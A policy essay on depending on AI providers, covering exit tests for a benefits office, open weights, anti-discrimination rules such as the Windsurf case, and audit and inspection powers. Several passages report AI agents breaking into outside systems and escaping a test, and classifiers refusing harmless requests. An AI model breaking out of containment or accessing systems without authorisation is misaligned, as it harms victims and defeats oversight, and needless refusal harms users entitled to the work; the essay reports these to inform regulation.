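| Urgent appeals marked as standard | 18 of 600 (3%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Standard appeals marked as urgent | 70 of 1,400 (5%) | 42 of 1,400 (3%) |
| Urgent appeals refused | 6 of 600 (1%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Standard appeals refused | 7 of 1,400 (0.5%) | 28 of 1,400 (2%) |

Over a year, the second model would put 100 urgent appeals in the ordinary queue, compared with 60 for the current one. To check whether the difference could be luck, the office looks at the cases that only one model missed. Say the second model alone missed 20 and the current model alone missed 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably real.

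The second model also raises fewer false alarms, which suggests that it applies a stricter definition of "urgent". A clearer prompt might fix this. The office would have to test the new prompt on fresh appeals, since it could easily end up with one that works only on the original 2,000.

Refusals are the bigger problem. The second model would refuse about 960 appeals a year, 200 of them urgent, while the current model refuses about 210. If each refusal takes staff 15 minutes, the extra ones would take almost 190 hours a year. The refusals would be much more harmful if the software treated a missing answer as "standard", because nobody would look at the urgent appeals quickly.

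If a revised prompt works, the office can run both models for eight weeks, with the current one still making the decisions. It would receive about 6,150 appeals in that time, around 300 of them urgent. If the models disagreed on 8 per cent and staff spent ten minutes on each disagreement, the reviews would take about 82 hours. The office could manage a longer trial, but a provider might not leave time for one after announcing a withdrawal. In June, users lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the US government's order arrived. The office therefore needs to run the trial before any withdrawal is announced and repeat the tests when either model changes.

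The office should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. For example, the second model might fail if it misses more than 4 per cent of urgent appeals, does clearly worse for one language group or refuses more cases than staff can handle. The exit would also fail if the office lacked security approval to use the model on the day it was needed. The model in the table would fail because it misses more than 4 per cent of urgent appeals.

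Staff could be the best emergency fallback. Sorting the 770 appeals that arrive each week would take 77 hours at six minutes each, which is about the weekly work of two full-time employees. The office would need to keep enough people who know how to sort appeals.

### What the office could move to

A second closed model is usually the most capable replacement and the easiest to install. It is also cheap to keep ready. At 10,000 tokens per appeal and $3 per million tokens, sorting a year's appeals would cost $1,200. But the second model's provider can also change or withdraw it, and one US government order could cover several American providers.

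An open-weight model on the office's own machines removes those risks. The office can keep the same version indefinitely, and Grogan argues that a government holding the weights does not depend on a supplier's policies or finances. Local copies also fit the University of Surrey researchers' advice to guard against a foreign "kill switch". But the office then has to maintain and secure the system itself.

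The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and most come from China. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that open models had reached frontier performance, but this overstates their performance on the hardest work, such as the security research in which, according to Anthropic, no other model matched Mythos 5. The gap may not matter for sorting appeals, and the office can check this with its exit test.

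Running a large model locally takes expensive hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory, so it requires at least two chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, renting two chips all year would cost about $52,600, or 44 times what the office would pay for the closed model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, it needs at least nine such chips, which would cost more than $236,000 a year.

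Most of this cost is fixed, so it makes sense for many offices to share the machines. An office could also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, which would be far cheaper at this volume. The office would then depend on the host, but could switch to another.

New open-weight models may not always be available. Xu and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Existing copies of Llama still work, but anyone relying on Meta for a better open-weight model would have to find another provider.

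A publicly funded model could provide a more dependable supply. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released one, Apertus, in September 2025. Its two original versions have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can examine how the model was built. The larger version is only about a tenth of the size of DeepSeek's V3 and is unlikely to match current frontier models on difficult work. It might still be good enough to sort appeals, and running it locally would cost about as much as running other 70-billion-parameter models.

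Public funding does not settle who gets to use the computers. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that open weights without public computing capacity leave auditing to whoever owns the chips, while public capacity without open weights makes the people who allocate access to closed models the new gatekeepers. The essay is an opinion piece, but its practical point is sound. The benefits office needs both a model it can keep and machines it can use in an emergency.

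### The case for open weights, and the risk

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It argues that open weights protect customers from lock-in to one provider, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories and read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models.

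Many signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models, and cloud companies can charge for hosting them. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. These interests are a good reason to look closely at the arguments, though they don't make either side wrong.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that developers cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models. Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders. The letter's argument is strongest for software, where defenders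 can fix a flaw once they find it. It is much less reassuring about biological weapons, because finding out how a pathogen could spread does not immediately protect people from it.

Published model weights can't be recalled, which protects the benefits office from losing its model but also means that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one. The office doesn't need the newest frontier model to sort appeals, though. Governments could give many users like it a workable fallback by encouraging the release of models whose risks are already well understood, while requiring much stricter testing before anyone publishes the weights of a more dangerous model.

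### Would easy switching reward weak safeguards?

Portability could make it easier for customers to leave a careful provider. Suppose a company loses $40,000 a year because its provider's model refuses some requests that a less careful provider would accept. Switching would save the company $80,000 over two years. It would stay if switching cost $100,000, but leave if portability reduced that cost to $20,000, and the careful provider would then lose a customer because of its safeguards.

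Other customers would use the same freedom to choose a safer model. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a counter-terrorism safety test, and argues that such results matter only if people can act on them. Parents worried about what a chatbot tells their children may well switch for safety, but a company has less reason to switch when the harm falls on strangers.

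Minimum safety rules can protect those strangers if the rules apply to every provider the customer could realistically move to and regulators can check compliance. If every provider had to refuse help with biological weapons, a customer could not get that help by switching. Customers could still leave a provider that blocked too many harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did during routine coding after Fable 5 returned. The risk of losing them would give providers a reason to make their safeguards more precise.

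Providers would still feel pressure to drop any safeguards beyond the minimum, so regulators would have to raise that minimum as they learned about new dangers. Open-weight models need additional rules because users can download them and remove the safeguards. A regulator could require developers to test these models before publishing them, and hold organisations responsible for how they use them. A lender, for example, could be liable for pushing customers into loans they can't afford, whichever model gave the advice.

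## Rights to use a model and rights to inspect it

The law could give outsiders two kinds of access to a frontier model. *Access to use* is a right to buy or receive a model's services on fair terms, and mainly helps customers and rivals. *Access to inspect* is a right to examine a model, its records and its tests independently of the provider, and helps the people who oversee the provider.

Suppose a model starts refusing to tell a hospital's pharmacists which combinations of drugs cause an overdose. If the hospital had a right to use the model, the provider would have to keep offering it to the hospital on the same terms as other hospitals. The hospital would still not know why the model had changed, or whether anyone had tested the change on pharmacists' questions. A medicines regulator with a right to inspect the model could read the provider's tests and find out. But if the provider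 then closed the hospital's account, the regulator could not use that right to make the provider reopen it.

The two rights overlap a little because many outside researchers test models through ordinary accounts. A provider that can close any account for any reason can therefore close the account a critic uses for testing.

### How Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf's coding tool relied heavily on Claude, and Anthropic sold a competing tool, Claude Code. On 5 May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude 3 models (Ramzanali and Rajan, *AI Neutrality*, 2026).

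Windsurf replied publicly in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of Cognition, which later bought the company. Windsurf wrote that it had always been willing to pay. Other companies hosted the same models but could not supply enough capacity at short notice. Windsurf therefore stopped offering Claude to free users unless they supplied their own Anthropic key, and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Some frustrated users still left for competitors, even though Windsurf had a good substitute ready.

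Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI, and also mentioned limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). A shortage would explain why Anthropic turned some customers away, but not why it chose Windsurf. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf also did not get direct access to Claude 4 on launch day, unlike tools such as Cursor and Cognition's Devin.

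OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. Cognition announced on 14 July that it would buy the company, and two days later Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have had more capacity by then, but the timing suggests that Windsurf's prospective owner mattered more.

### What counts as unjust discrimination

In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler proposed barring model providers from "unjust discrimination in pricing, speed, or quality of service". Under their proposal, providers could not cut off a customer for competing with them or use customers' data to copy those customers' products. Railways and telephone companies have long had similar duties.

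The draft statute that Ramzanali and Rajan published in January requires providers to treat "similarly situated" customers equally, and counts a provider's own applications among those customers. It covers every company that offers a model, so a start-up would not have to prove that its provider was a monopolist, which the essential facilities doctrine requires. Ramzanali and Rajan worry about "serial monopoly", in which one provider after another leads for a few months. A start-up could fail in those months, long before a court had defined the market.

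The draft allows different service at different prices, as long as the difference is reasonable. It would probably divide ordinary cases like this:

| | Probably fair | Probably unjust |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A discount for anyone who spends $10 million a year | The same discount only for a start-up the provider partly owns |
| Speed | A faster service that anyone can buy | Slower answers for rivals that pay the same price |
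| New versions | Early access for customers who meet published security standards | Launch-day access for every coding tool except one |
| Quality | The same refusal policy for all medical software | Answers about doses only in the provider's own medical app |

A provider could obey this rule and still treat all its customers badly. If the provider made its model refuse overdose questions from every pharmacist, no hospital could complain of discrimination. The rule protects a customer from being singled out, but it gives the public no say in an alignment decision that affects all customers.

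Equal prices can also fail to protect rivals when a provider sells to itself. Suppose a provider charges $15 per million tokens, and a busy programmer uses 20 million tokens a month. A rival coding tool pays the provider $300 a month to serve that programmer. The provider sells its own tool for $200 a month and charges its coding division the same $300. The division loses $100 on paper, but if running the model costs only $100, the company as a whole makes $100. The rival cannot match the $200 price without losing money.

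### Rules for utilities

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes a broader case for treating parts of the AI industry like utilities. Its options include equal access, published prices, rates set by a regulator, common interfaces and publicly owned computing.

Structural separation keeps a company out of certain lines of business. A 1906 US law, for example, stopped railways from carrying most goods made by companies in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss this approach. They apply it mainly to cloud companies and suggest equal-access rules for models. If lawmakers separated models from applications as well, the coding division in the example would become an independent company and really would lose $100 on each busy programmer.

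Separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns. To enforce equal treatment, it has to monitor prices and service, or wait for complaints from companies that may be afraid to report their own supplier. But separating OpenAI's models from ChatGPT would be drastic, and a provider learns a lot about its model's faults from running its own products. Equal treatment seems the better rule to try first, provided customers can complain without giving their names to the provider.

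### Refusing a dangerous customer

A provider sometimes has good reason to refuse a customer. The draft statute does not require it to serve companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or on US sanctions lists. But the clause on fraud and security is badly worded, and its literal meaning is that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against malicious activity. Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that a provider may refuse service to protect against such activity, because they call for that exception elsewhere in the paper.

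Even with that corrected, the exception would not clearly cover a legal but dangerous product, such as medical software that lets doctors accept suggested doses without checking them. Two of Narechania and Sitaraman's suggestions could also conflict. Equal access would require a provider to serve nearly everyone, while liability for what its customers do would push it to screen them.

A provider needs to know in advance which refusals are legal, and a customer needs a quick way to challenge one. The draft would make providers publish their policies on denying service. Lawmakers could build on that with a procedure like this:

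1. The provider publishes its grounds for refusal. They might include illegal use, attempts to defeat safeguards, serious danger to other people, unpaid bills, and a shortage of capacity with a stated order of priority. Competing with the provider is not a valid ground.
2. When it refuses a customer, it names the ground and discloses its evidence. It can show the evidence only to the reviewer if disclosure would help attackers.
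3. It gives 30 days' notice, unless the danger is urgent enough for an immediate suspension.
4. The customer can appeal to an outside reviewer, who decides within ten working days.

Under this rule, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf merely because of the reported sale. It could have cited a shortage if it had applied the same order of priority to Cursor and Devin. If OpenAI had completed the purchase, Anthropic might have feared that OpenAI would train its models on Claude's answers. A reviewer could have let Windsurf keep its access on condition that nobody used the answers for training. Windsurf would have had a decision in two weeks, whereas it actually waited six weeks to get direct access back.

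Whether the customer keeps its access during the review should depend on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a suspension would cost a harmless customer $200,000, while continuing to serve a dangerous one would cause $20 million of harm. If p is the probability that the customer is dangerous, suspension is the better choice when

p × $20,000,000 > (1 − p) × $200,000,

which means when p is above about 1 per cent. If the possible harm were only $200,000, p would have to be above 50 per cent. A provider should therefore be able to suspend someone it suspects of making a biological weapon on fairly slight evidence, but should need much more to suspend a coding tool that it suspects of sharing passwords.

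A provider that holds a model back from everyone isn't discriminating, and this rule should not let anyone force a release. A model like Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, is a harder case. A bank that didn't get access could reasonably ask the reviewer whether it met the same security standards as the banks that did, without asking to relax those standards.

### Who could judge a refusal

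Ramzanali and Rajan do not settle who should handle enforcement. They mention the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and a possible new digital regulator, with a role for state attorneys general and private lawsuits. A competition agency has experience recognising excuses for excluding a rival, but less experience judging whether a way around a model's safeguards is dangerous.

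Staff at the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models would understand the technical evidence. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), they have been reporting informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about their independence. A customer out of favour with the White House might not expect a fair hearing.

A standing panel with a security expert, a competition lawyer and someone from the relevant industry's regulator would be a better choice. All the providers could pay for it through a levy, but none of them would choose its members. For the medical software, the medical regulator's view should carry the most weight, because danger to patients is different from the platform security that EU judges accepted as a ground for refusal in *Android Auto*.

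### Investment and prices

The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) argues against prescriptive AI rules in general. It says that compliance costs keep small firms out of the market and that badly aimed rules prohibit useful products while missing real harms. The point about compliance costs is a fair criticism of the draft statute, which covers a ten-person laboratory as well as Google. Congress could exempt providers below a certain revenue.

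Providers might also invest less in models if they could not favour their own applications. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that favouritism discourages everyone else from investing. They cite economic work on "kill zones", where investors avoid start-ups that a dominant platform could easily crush. That work concerns older technology platforms, so it is still uncertain how the two effects compare for AI models.

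A regulator that set prices would have a harder job than one that enforced equal treatment. Regulators can spread the cost of a power station over forty years, but they would have to guess how long a model will sell. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and customers use a million billion tokens a year. If the model stays on sale for a year, the price has to include $2 per million tokens for training. If a better model replaces it after six months, the training charge rises to $4. Setting prices would make sense only if competition had largely disappeared.

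### What auditors can learn from questions alone

An auditor with "black-box" access can question a model and read its answers, much like a customer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) found that recent audits of leading systems had mostly relied on this access. With "white-box" access, auditors can also study the model's inner workings, design stronger attacks and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's training methods, data and internal test results.

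Sending a model requests is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one request in a million. An auditor who sends 10,000 random requests has a 99 per cent chance of missing the failure. If the public sends a billion requests a day, it happens about a thousand times a day. The auditor might be able to find out which requests cause it from the company's own test records.

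Other safety claims are about the company rather than the model. If a provider claims that thieves could not steal its weights, nobody can confirm this by querying the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Black-box tests show how the system really behaves, and they avoid the risk that wider access could expose trade secrets or help attackers. However, the tests don't show how the system behaves for the public if the provider gives auditors different answers.

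Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much extra access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's inner workings each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They gave the auditors three tasks:

- **Unfairness:** To estimate how differently a model treated two groups, auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from internal access. The outputs already contained most of what they needed.
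- **Cheating by the developer:** Here the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors who saw only the model's predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Internal access helped considerably.
- **Lies:** Auditors tried to tell lies from honest answers by four open-weight language models. Their score is the chance of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing. Without internal access, 3,000 examples gave a score of 0.90. With one internal layer, 100 examples gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98.

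Even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. The first two tasks also used small artificial models, so the numbers may not carry over to frontier ones. But the pattern suggests to lawmakers that access could be matched to the claim under test. More queries may be enough to check for bias, while an auditor who suspects the provider of cheating needs to see inside the model.

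### The European Union's inspection powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office a right to inspect general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, along with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

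The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that pose systemic risks had to answer additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

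The EU AI Office then turned to particular incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office had questioned OpenAI about its agent's attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

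A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The enforcement reported so far consists of requests for information. Evaluating models would take far more work, and the unit responsible had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each company that received a request.

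### Researchers and incident reports

Independent researchers could do some of this work. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets them obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. If a platform objects on security or confidentiality grounds, it must propose another way of providing the data, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

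A similar law for model providers could let a university study how often a model refuses pharmacists' questions, perhaps on the provider's own computers so that patients' records stay there. The provider would not choose the researchers or control what they published. The right would still need enforcement. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites research that found that API restrictions at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta blocked the independent checks that transparency rules rely on.

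Mandatory incident reports help regulators decide what to investigate. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting duty, because the law focuses on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems can fall outside the law if nobody is hurt. A better definition would include any unauthorised entry into an outside system, whether or not the model was being tested. The developer should also have to warn the victim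 directly, because Australia would not have learned of the breach of its Medicare portal from a report to California officials.

### How audits fail

The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was very limited. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Researchers working under these limits can answer the agreed questions well and still miss the most important problem.

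BNN Bloomberg's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited trade secrets in seeking considerable power over what outside evaluators publish. Some secrets need protection, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard. But if the provider decides what to remove, readers can't tell whether it removed a security detail or an embarrassing result. An independent official could make that decision instead and note how much was removed.

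Governments can also withhold information about how models are tested. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the US government shows its framework for reviewing new models only to participating companies. The government later refused to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the tests are.

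An auditor who depends on the audited company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The same arrangement could work for AI audits, although judging a frontier model is much harder than measuring pollution.

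Choosing auditors would still be contentious. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Under a voluntary system, the provider can choose its own auditors. While Anthropic was withholding its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute in September, it promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

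Audits also achieve little without serious penalties, as in Burnat and Davidson's model. Mills describes a US Senate bill, introduced in September, that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation could then cost a company up to about $91 million over a year. A company with billions in revenue might rather pay that than withdraw its best-selling model.

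### Would a dependent government use its powers?

Suppose a government inspector finds a fault that will cost the public €1 billion, but withdrawing the model would cost hospitals, firms and public offices €3 billion in disruption. The government would probably leave the model in place, and the provider could expect this. If those users had tested replacements and could switch for €300 million, the threat of withdrawal would be believable.

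The US government did act against a supplier it relied on when it excluded Anthropic from federal contracts. It also forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but few users depended on them yet. Neither case shows what the government would do about a fault in a model that hospitals had been using for two years.

A regulator needs penalties it can realistically use, such as daily fines or a ban on signing new customers until the provider fixes the fault. The agency that inspects models should be separate from the departments that buy them. If the agency had to publish serious findings within a fixed time, a government that chose to do nothing would at least have to explain why.
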